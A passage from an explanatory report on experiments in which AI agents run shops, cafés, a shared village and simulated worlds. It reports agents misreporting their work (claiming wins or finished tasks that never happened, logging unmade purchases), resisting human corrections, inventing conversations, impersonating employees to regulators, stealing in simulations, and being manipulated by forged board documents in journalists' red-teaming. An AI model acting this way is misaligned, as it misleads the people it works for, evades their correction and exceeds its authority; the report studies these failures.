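This failure did little harm, since the agents had been brainstorming for only five minutes. The political scientist Andy Hall saw the same thing happen to agents he had asked to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. Kozobarich reports that the constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and that the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy, although they had incentives to make policy. They added more process even after writing that they must avoid getting bogged down in it.

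In the Village, a distraction of this kind could last for days. In November 2025, the agents' goal was to start blogs and join the online conversation. Davis (2025) noticed in *The Best Lack All Conviction* that they seemed to be spending most of their time fixing an automated process for some code left over from October's anti-poverty goal. o3 had been working on it and drawn the others in. By 27 November, o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing for ten days, and Davis still could not find out what the code was for.

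Agents are drawn to procedure partly because they can always do more of it. They can write another protocol without waiting for a stranger to reply or getting past a CAPTCHA, and the result looks like progress.

### Stopping early and waiting around

An agent with an open-ended goal, such as promoting a blog, has to judge for itself when it has finished, whereas a search for a mathematical counterexample ends when one is found. Kozobarich argues that agents without a clear endpoint rely on cues such as how much they have produced or whether the others are stopping. When one agent in the Village announced that it was wrapping up for the day, others often did the same.

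Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a run of short sessions full of technical problems, kept promising to make progress next time, and then quit 80 minutes early. AI Digest eventually added an automatic message to nudge idle agents, and Sonnet needed several nudges before it started working again. Kimi K2.6, which joined in the last days of the 2026 fundraiser, posted on message boards for AIs and then waited.

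Other agents stopped because they wrongly believed, or at least reported, that they had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.1 said it was winning at Mahjong when it had not matched any tiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, but it had no robot and had not run any tests.

A nudge can restart an idle agent, but it doesn't define what counts as finishing. An agent that has run out of useful things to do may respond by writing another planning document. Assigning it a result to produce that someone else can check works better.

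### Why the archives did not help

The agents knew that they forgot things, so they wrote a great deal down for their future selves, including handoff notes, lists of lessons, essays and even poems. Kozobarich found that they rarely reread these documents. They wrote guides for newcomers but did not show them to newcomers, and they relearned lessons that were already in their own documents. Giving them a tool to search the Village's history made little difference.

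*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of what shared records add. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food to survive. An agent lived for at most 100 time steps but could have offspring, and a run could last 3,000 steps. Agents could leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each. In one, agents could write artifacts but nobody could see them afterwards.

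| Version | Average time until the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Artifacts invisible after writing | 2,251 steps | 3.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps, not just the current one | 755 steps | 2.8 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 steps | 9.6 |

When agents could not read the artifacts, their groups had the least collective memory and division of labour, and split into more communities. But these populations lasted the longest, and the researchers suggest this is probably because the agents had less to process. Agents that could see further into the past survived only a short time, which fits that explanation. The agents in the creative version wrote the most and neglected to find food or reproduce, a fatal form of the problem that Hall's agents had.

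So readable records helped agents organize themselves but did not keep them alive longer. The first result is partly a product of the method. The researchers counted exchanges of artifacts as one sign that two agents belonged to the same community, so removing artifacts was bound to make communities look more fragmented. Claude models also did the rating, and five runs per version is few when populations vary this much.

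Kozobarich concludes that records matter only when agents reuse them. *TerraLingua* supports this indirectly, because its agents could not read the hidden artifacts, whereas the Village's agents had access to their archives but mostly didn't read them.

Agents also fail to act on evidence already in the record of their own run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude examine 95 failed multi-agent runs, most only tens of steps long. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 60 of the 68, though in 19 of those 60 an agent acknowledged it. Agents or tools detected a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

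These runs were short, so agents evidently don't need months of compressed memory to ignore evidence they already have. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents use such evidence and succeed. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, and that checking beliefs against the outside world could have caught 43%. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the fault was in the plan or the instructions, and the agents would have repeated it. These are judgements based on the records, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

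### When people corrected the agents

Kozobarich says that agents in the Village usually accept correction when a person points out a shared mistake, with some striking exceptions. Several people repeatedly told the agents that the contact list had never existed, but the agents kept searching for it before they finally accepted this. A staff member also had to tell them that their sign-up form had not lost any responses, and explained that one agent had probably hallucinated the loss before they all recorded it.

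Kozobarich describes an incident in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it did not exist, they took this as gaslighting. Their logs showed that they had searched for the document and discussed it, which was not evidence that it was real. A history of the Village, written by Claude Opus 4.5, later said that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements", an account that would teach anyone who read it to resist the next correction.

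During the sabotage game, the agents voted out the second copy of Opus 4.5, which ran in Claude Code, after it had technical trouble. The next day, staff confirmed that the trouble was real. The agents acknowledged this but did not reverse their vote. Leaving it in place made little practical difference, because a vote lasted only until the next morning. However, one agent then recorded in its memory that the second copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

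Davis describes a case in which a reader corrected an agent's mistake. Davis had commented on Opus 4.5's blog, and Opus 4.5 had replied. Sonnet 4.5 mistook itself for Opus 4.5, looked for the comment on its own blog, and announced that the comment did not exist. Opus 4.5 then misread the website's interface, decided that it had hallucinated its reply, and repeated this in a published post on gullibility. When a reader told Opus 4.5 that the page showed two replies from it, it accepted the correction immediately.

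Opus 4.5 could confirm this correction by looking at the page. It is much harder to confirm that a file never existed, because an agent that can't find it can always conclude that someone moved it. This may be why the agents resisted some corrections and not others, although a few incidents involving different models are too little evidence to be sure. If an agent accepts a correction in the chat but leaves the old entry in the memory files, the mistake can return in the next session.

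### What newer models fixed

The crudest failures became less common during 2025. By the end of the year, the newer agents were generally more truthful, and Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 invent a budget or a phone, as o3 had. Some of this improvement came from AI Digest removing o3 after it had spread false information for months.

The group's habits of agreeing too easily and documenting too much lasted longer. The denied confession and the vote against GPT-5 happened in March 2026, with Opus 4.6 in the group. The following month, the fundraising agents were still using a false figure for the previous year's total. In June, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, the agents made 253 web pages to document a three-hour event. Larger models were not always harder to mislead either in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The smallest Qwen3 model they tested dropped 89% of its correct answers in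 at least one of the four group set-ups, and the largest, with about thirty times as many parameters, dropped 92%.

The most encouraging evidence comes from the autumn of 2026, when agents checked Claude Opus 5's mathematics. These agents were newer models, but they also had an easier kind of claim to check, because any of them could read the code and rerun it. A fairer test would give the same agents a false claim like o3's, with no evidence except a teammate's word.

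## Did managers and specialists help the agents in Project Vend?

AI Digest mostly let the agents in the Village decide who would do what, but Anthropic assigned the jobs in the second phase of Project Vend. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. It added a second agent to manage the shopkeeping agent and a third to take charge of merchandise. The shop lost money with one agent and eventually made money with three, but Anthropic doubts that the manager helped.

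### One agent alone

In the first phase, in spring 2025, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius ran the shop alone, with a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. Employees asked it for products over Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius found suppliers quickly but charged too little. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of cubes that Claudius priced below what it had paid. Claudius also missed a chance to profit when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. It said only that it would keep the request in mind.

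Claudius also had trouble sticking to decisions. An employee questioned why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that Sarah did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the TV show. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

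Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. After that it went back to normal. This second false memory apparently ended the episode after people's corrections had failed to. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

### Adding a manager and a specialist

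Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company reorganized the shop for the second phase. Claudius, upgraded to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, continued to deal with customers and sell food and drinks. An agent called Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and stress balls. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, managed them both, mainly to pressure Claudius to perform and give less away.

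Cash and Claudius talked in a Slack channel for agents. Cash used a tool to set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and reminded Claudius that the shop had earned $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, but it miscalculated the remaining gap by $63.55. In the same message, Cash banned profit margins below 50% and said it had to approve all financial decisions.

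Anthropic reports these changes after Cash took over:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of discounts | Down about 80% |
| Number of items given away | Halved |
| Number of refunds | Tripled |
| Number of store credits | Doubled |
| Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently | Cash denied over 100 and approved about eight times as many |

Cash gave 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up all the revenue. Whether this saved money depends on how much each had cost before. If the original weekly costs were D for discounts, G for giveaways, R for refunds and C for store credits, and the average size of each stayed the same, Cash saved 0.8D + 0.5G and added 2R + C in new costs. For example, a shop that had been losing $100 a week to discounts and $40 to giveaways would save $100 a week. If it had also been paying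 out $30 in refunds and $40 in credits, the increase in those would cost another $100 and cancel the saving.

Anthropic gives no dollar amounts for these, so the calculation isn't possible for the real shop. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of Cash.

Anthropic introduced Cash to curb Claudius's generosity, but Cash approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests, so it is unlikely to have curbed it much. The approval rate is a little hard to interpret, though, because most of the requests may have been reasonable, and having to ask may have stopped Claudius from offering some discounts. Anthropic does not report how many of the approvals were mistakes.

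### Why the manager was a weak check

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. If Claudius is about to accept 100 bad deals, a manager that independently spots nine out of ten would let only ten through, but one that finds the same customers persuasive for the same reasons might let through nearly all of them, however carefully it reads the requests.

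The two agents did miss the same problem when a product engineer asked to fix a price now for onions to be bought in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price moved. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts in the United States, and Cash cancelled the deal. This is only weak evidence of a blind spot specific to the model, since many human managers have never heard of the law.

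The agents' overnight conversations are better evidence. Staff sometimes came in to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, after 12 hours and 47 minutes, Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement" of $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius replied with an ultimate final confirmation and said it had written 27 notes about the journey. Each agent agreed with the other and then made a bigger claim, much as the Village's agents did when they planned the Global Data Mosaic. Anthropic compares this with the "spiritual bliss" pattern it had described in Claude 4 models. Anthropic eventually stopped the conversations with more forceful prompts.

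Cash and Claudius did not have conflicting interests, so this was not a failure of cooperation in the sense used here. If anything, they got along too well, since Cash's job required it to disagree with Claudius. A model trained to be helpful may be poorly suited to that. Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of the shop's problems, because the agents made business decisions the way a friend who wants to be nice would.

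### An election and a forged board decision

Having a chief executive also gave people a new way to manipulate the shop, by claiming authority over it. When Anthropic let staff vote on a name for the new agent, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted for this name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers had to step in and give the job to Cash, as planned.

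By then, Anthropic's employees had been testing Claudius for months and were losing interest, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try both the phase-one and phase-two set-ups. The reporters talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The newspaper's columnist Joanna Stern wrote that after Cash arrived to restore order, a reporter produced forged documents in which the company's board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and told the shop to stop selling for profit. Cash and Claudius discussed the documents, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything became free again.

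Cash had no better way than Claudius to check whether the board had really met, although a second agent should be most useful in a case like this, when the first has accepted a forged document. A human manager would probably have called a board member. Anthropic could give agents a similar safeguard by accepting changes of authority only from particular accounts, which would work even if both agents believed the forgery.

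An Andon Labs agent called Vendo later did better against a forged letter. Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* how about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break Vendo before a conference. One used Claude to write a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and described a request as officially sanctioned. Vendo rejected it. However, the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, which models learn to refuse anyway, and Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson took the result as a sign that AIs will not readily supply illegal goods. The forged board decision at the Journal was a request for generosity, which agents are not taught to refuse in safety training.

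### What seems to have helped

Anthropic thinks Clothius was a more successful addition than Cash, partly because Clothius's job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Clothius handled custom products, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. The two had fewer decisions to negotiate than Claudius and Cash, the manager who had to approve Claudius's deals.

Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the stress ball was the best seller and had a margin of over 40%, though hats with the shop's name on them lost 50%. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, but this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and no longer had to pay someone else to engrave them. Clothius also had its own design tools. Perhaps Claudius would have done just as well with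 those tools, the machine and a popular stress ball.

The case is stronger for the checks that Anthropic built into the work, which it counts among its most effective changes. Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost. Prices rose and estimated waits got longer, but both became more realistic. These checks addressed the mistake that had caused the losses on metal cubes, and they didn't require a second agent.

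The new procedure also worked differently from Claudius's earlier plan to end discounts. Claudius had to remember that plan and choose to follow it each time a customer asked for a deal. Anthropic put the new procedure in the prompt, so Claudius saw it whenever the procedure was needed. Anthropic describes this as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters. But the agents that Andy Hall asked to write a constitution also had plenty of bureaucracy, and got less done because of it. The difference may be that Claudius's procedure required it to look something up before acting, while theirs mostly gave them more to debate.

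### What else changed

Project Vend cannot show how much of the improvement came from the way the agents were organized, because Anthropic changed other parts of the shop at the same time. It changed the model twice, added tools, rewrote prompts, and opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases and that it kept altering the system throughout.

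According to The Decoder's description of Anthropic's chart, the shop made heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits only from October. If Cash was using calendar quarters, its message about a third-quarter target means it was in charge by September at the latest, so hiring a manager did not immediately end the losing weeks. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, just before the steady profits began. The newer model is a plausible explanation for them, as are better tools and several months of adjusted prompts.

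Anthropic says its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if Cash had approved every request. The Wall Street Journal trial exposed the shop to people who had not yet lost interest, and they defeated it both with and without a manager. This suggests that the shop ran more smoothly at Anthropic partly because customers were pushing it less. But the reporters were trying to break the shop, so the trial is weak evidence of how it would do with ordinary customers.

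A direct test would run several shops at once with the same model, tools and customers, and give only some of them a manager. Some of those managers could run on a different company's model, to test Anthropic's explanation about shared blind spots. For Clothius, the fair comparison is with a single agent that has the same tools and products. Nobody has published a test like this for a real shop.

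### A store in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a full-sized store, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff. Unlike Claudius, which could not employ anyone, Luna manages the store's workers, though Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay.

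Luna has human superiors as well. In a post called *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it approved art consignment deals, changes to employees' schedules, and orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported the problem to what it calls the Board. Luna argues that it is responsible for the store's results even if it sometimes needs help.

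The division of work looks less impressive in one clerk's account, which Slashdot quotes from an article in IEEE Spectrum. He says it is almost as if he runs the store while an AI has a checklist. Luna, the AI, tracks deliveries and writes to vendors, and the clerks do the physical work. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because doing so would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Still, he calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

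In August 2026, the store dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it. Luna gave the employee warnings and extra training but did not go further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

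Like Claudius with its discount codes, Luna made a sensible rule but didn't keep to it without help. The policy was still in Luna's memory, but nothing prompted it to look there when the employee arrived late for the tenth time. A simple automatic check, such as a message after every third late arrival, might have helped more than another manager.

The store had not made a profit by then. In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had predicted a profit within three months and that the founders considered this unlikely. By mid-September, the store's $100,000 was down to $60,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of the tokens Luna used. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and had to order a root beer from Luna by telephone while the clerk stood at the counter.

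### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona as manager and human baristas. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. About 30 people, some with PhDs, applied for a barista job, and Mona picked someone with four years' experience making coffee. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

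Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. It bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff told it the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf for customers to see. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. That could explain why Mona bought too much of some items, but not why it bought eggs for a café with no stove in the first place.

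Some of the errors wasted outsiders' time. Mona sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to change an order, and the police sent back its application for outdoor seating, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Andon Labs' own account of these errors in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) and argues that such experiments should have a person check any action that affects people who did not agree to take part. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

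At first Mona ran on Google's Gemini, but by June, Andon Labs had switched it to GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models managed the café. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that one barista found the earlier Mona relaxed and open to ideas, while the new one counted supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, the new Mona had not ordered any buns for the café. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff and arranged a 5 a.m. delivery when the café was locked.

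The role had stayed the same while the model changed, so this is some evidence that a manager's style depends more on its model than on its job title. But the café was also running out of money by then, which might make any manager stricter, and the comparison is based on one barista's observations.

Sales started reasonably well, with PYMNTS reporting 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in the first two weeks. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) put total sales at just over $5,700 and said that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, much of it spent on one-time setup costs. When Nextgov/FCW visited in June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from a larger starting sum of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000). By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*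 that on many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Could people do much better?

Petersson, the co-founder, told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that the vending machine at Anthropic had been doing so well after six months that it was becoming boring. A year in, he said of the machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better," though he admits that the store and the café are messier. He thinks AI can already run a vending business and is perhaps two years away from running something like Walmart and five from health care.

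The steady profits from October 2025 give the claim some support. But nobody has run the same machine with a human shopkeeper for comparison, and Anthropic said in December 2025 that its agents still needed a lot of human support. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Since the agents needed this much help to run a small fridge, it seems a human shopkeeper could easily do better.

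Petersson also stands to gain if people believe him. Andon Labs' profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*) describes the company's aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September 2026, the company announced Pion, a platform that lets others hand over a business to agents in the same way. Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the company. That seems too harsh, since Andon Labs has published embarrassing details about both businesses, though such details also attract attention.

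The agents' errors are better evidence than their poor sales that a person would have done better. An experienced manager would not buy eggs for a café with no stove or arrange a delivery to a locked door, and would probably remember ordering thousands of gloves. The poor sales in San Francisco and Stockholm do not show the same thing, because new shops and cafés often lose money, and a human manager's wages would also use up the revenue from ten purchases a day.

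Adding more agents has not obviously solved this. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs' businesses now use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, a more elaborate version of the arrangement in Project Vend. Yet Vendo lost track of several orders when the Fortune journalists sent it dozens of requests at once. It recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson said agents are very good at a single task but get overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. After Luna's first dismissal, he said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

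## Do agents in simulated worlds form lasting roles and rules?

Anthropic assigned jobs to the agents in its shop, whereas Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) tested whether agents in Minecraft would find jobs for themselves. Altera also gave them a tax law that they could amend. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, but the experiments are still useful because Altera removed parts of its agents to see which behaviour depended on them. Emergence World (2026) ran for much longer, but its researchers assigned the roles in advance and varied only the model.

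### Keeping speech and action consistent

An agent in the AI Village takes one action at a time and waits for the result. That would be a handicap in Minecraft, where an agent may have to react to a threat while it is still planning. Altera therefore built each agent out of ten modules that run in parallel, including memory, goal-setting, speech, social awareness and skill execution. Every module reads from and writes to a shared record of the agent's state. The modules run at different speeds, with small, fast neural networks for reflexes and slower processing for goal-setting.

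Parallel modules can contradict each other, as with the agent that promised its neighbour a pickaxe and went exploring. To prevent this, Altera gave one module, the cognitive controller, sole responsibility for high-level decisions. The controller receives only a filtered part of the agent's state, decides what to do, and passes the decision to the other modules. The speech module's output then has to match that decision, so an agent that has decided to explore should tell its neighbour that it can't help. A single model call could have produced both the words and the action, but Altera expected this to become impractical once an agent also had to control its gaze, face and limbs.

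The filter also lets designers choose what an agent pays attention to. Altera notes that a filter that always lets social information through can make agents highly sociable. Altera never tested agents without the controller, and even its stripped-down baseline agent had one, so the experiments do not show how much the controller helped.

### Thirty villagers with the same personality

For the role experiment, Altera ran three simulations per condition, each with 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. The agents all had the same personality, the same memories of where to find farmland, forest and ore, and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Every few seconds, each agent received a prompt describing what the others were doing and generated its own subgoal. Afterwards, Altera used GPT-4o to infer each agent's role, such as farmer, miner, guard or blacksmith,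 from rolling sets of five subgoals.

The agents took on different roles and mostly kept them. When Altera removed the social-awareness module, which let agents form profiles of one another, their roles became more alike and stopped lasting. This makes sense because 30 copies of one model with the same personality and goal tend to choose the same job unless they can see that another agent is already doing it.

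GPT-4o's role labels matched what the agents did as well as what they said. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and guards crafted fences.

However, the prompt may explain much of the persistence. In it, Altera told agents to keep any subgoal they had not yet accomplished. Ensuring a stable food supply is never finished, so an agent that followed the instruction would keep farming indefinitely. Altera's example of a persistent farmer is an agent that set itself a goal in almost the same words five times in a row. Altera does not report whether the agents without the social module had the same instruction. If they did, it was not enough to keep them in their roles.

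The role labels were also imprecise. The prompt told agents not to become builders, yet some were labeled builders in the results. Altera's example of an engineer is an agent that wanted to automate a farm, and Altera acknowledges that this agent could equally count as a farmer.

In other runs, Altera changed the shared goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages whose goal was to become a military society, and curators and collectors only in villages whose goal was to become an artistic one. The agents could evidently work out which jobs suited a goal, but Altera had chosen the goal.

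### Why varied roles may not be lasting ones

Altera measured the variety of roles with entropy. If p is the share of agents in a given role, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the roles. A village of 30 farmers has an entropy of 0. With 20 farmers, 5 miners and 5 guards, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so

H = (2/3 × 0.585) + (1/6 × 2.585) + (1/6 × 2.585) ≈ 1.25 bits.

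Six roles with five agents in each give log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, which is the highest possible value for six roles.

Entropy depends only on how many agents hold each role, so it does not change when agents swap roles. If every agent in the village with six equal roles moved to the next role each minute, the entropy would stay at 2.58 bits even though no agent kept a role for more than a minute.

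Persistence needs its own measure. A simple one is the share of agents, S, that have the same role at two different times. Some will match by chance, and if the village reshuffled its roles at random, the expected share would be Σp². That is 50% in the village with 20 farmers and 17% in the one with six equal roles. A corrected score is

(S − Σp²) / (1 − Σp²),

which is 1 if everyone keeps their role and averages 0 if the roles are reshuffled at random. If 75% of agents keep their role, the village of mostly farmers scores 0.5 and the more varied one scores 0.7.

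The two times being compared also have to be far enough apart. Consecutive sets of five subgoals have four in common, so GPT-4o would usually give both sets the same label even if the agent was starting to change. Five subgoals cover 25 to 50 seconds, so a fair comparison needs a gap of about a minute, and a claim about lasting roles needs a gap of days. Altera plotted each agent's role over time and describes the roles as largely persistent, but it gives no persistence score, and each run ended after 20 minutes.

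### Voting on a tax

In the tax experiment, *Project Sid* gave 25 agents a constitution that required them to put 20% of their belongings in a community chest. The agents had different occupations and could do what they liked between collections, which came every two minutes. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxes, and another managed the election remotely.

Each run lasted 20 minutes. The agents paid tax five times under the original law. Meanwhile, they commented on the constitution, the election manager turned their comments into amendments, and the 25 voters approved or rejected them. Halfway through, every agent received the new constitution, and five more tax collections followed.

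In one run with anti-tax campaigners, voters cut the tax rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. Across four simulations per condition, agents paid more after the change when the campaigners supported taxes and less when they opposed them.

Altera also ran versions in which the agents heard the same campaigns but the constitution could not change, and payments stayed constant. This is the experiment's most convincing result, because it shows that the agents were following the written law and not just the campaigners' opinions. Agents without the social, goal and grounding modules paid more after the constitution changed, whichever side was campaigning.

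The agents had less to do with the content of the new law, which the researchers had in effect proposed. The prompt for one anti-tax campaigner, a warrior called Thorin, included the view that the rate should be around 5–10%. The agents spread this proposal and voted for exactly that range.

It is also unclear whether paying tax counts as cooperation. Altera left out police, so an agent could have kept its belongings while others put theirs in the tax chest. But the agents had the law in writing and received a signal whenever tax was due, so they may have paid simply because language models tend to follow instructions. A harder test would make food so scarce that an agent could starve if it paid. In several runs, a villager whose occupation was guard did go beyond its instructions by deciding to protect the chests.

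### Five hundred agents and a ready-made religion

The largest run Altera analysed had 500 agents and lasted two and a half hours. About 200 of the agents were in six towns, and the rest were in the countryside. Altera also tried running more than 1,000 agents, but this overloaded its Minecraft server and some agents stopped responding.

Twenty of the 500 agents were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera prompted them to convert as many people as possible. It counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both counts were still rising after two hours, and the religion spread to other towns as priests and converts travelled.

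These counts show that the agents passed on words, but not that they adopted a belief. An agent that said it wanted nothing to do with the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert. Altera's method also let agents move up the scale from unconverted to direct convert but never down, so the totals could not have fallen even if every convert had lost interest.

Topics that the agents introduced themselves are better evidence of local culture. Agents in Woodhaven often talked about the environment, while pranks were popular in Clearwater, and topics gained and lost popularity at different times in different towns. Altera did not assign these interests to the towns, but it gave the agents random personalities, so one town could have started with more pranksters. A single run cannot rule this out.

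Altera acknowledges that its agents had no vision and little spatial reasoning, so they could not build things together. They also lacked strong drives such as survival, curiosity and community. Because their models had learned from human writing, Altera says the agents could not show how democracy or money might arise from nothing. In the tax experiment, Altera supplied the constitution, the election and the tax, so the agents did not have to invent them.

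### Life and death in Emergence World

Emergence World gave its agents one of the drives that Altera thought were missing. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs compute credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote every few days on who deserves a grant. Agents can also ask for credits as a gift or steal them.

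Akkil and colleagues describe five worlds. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model, with a different model in each world. The fifth world mixed all four models. Every world had the same map, roles, tools and founding constitution. Agents could propose laws at the town hall, and a proposal passed with 70% support. An administrator, a language model outside the population, then carried it out. It could amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent.

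The survival and crime figures below come from the company's web report, in which Akkil and colleagues describe one representative run per world.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
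| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | Few, mostly in favour | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Many, around 55% in favour | 15 |

The Grok agents started fighting on the first day. Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back within a minute, and about an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, so a single theft can leave an agent unable to recharge. The GPT-5 mini agents hardly harmed one another, but they did not do what they needed to survive.

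Akkil and colleagues wrote the roles into the prompts, so these worlds cannot show whether agents would have divided the work on their own. The worlds could have shown whether agents keep to an assigned role for two weeks, but none of the paper's eleven indicators measures this.

One suggestive case comes from the mixed world. Lovely, a Claude agent with the role of community anchor, kept that role and also took up research. It built a monument to agents who had died, which suited its job of preserving the community's history. On day 12, it published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions to check later. The analysis cited earlier work by Kade, the other Claude agent, whose role was risk researcher. The prompt had encouraged research by calling scientific exploration the "richest calling" in the world.

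### What counted as a crime

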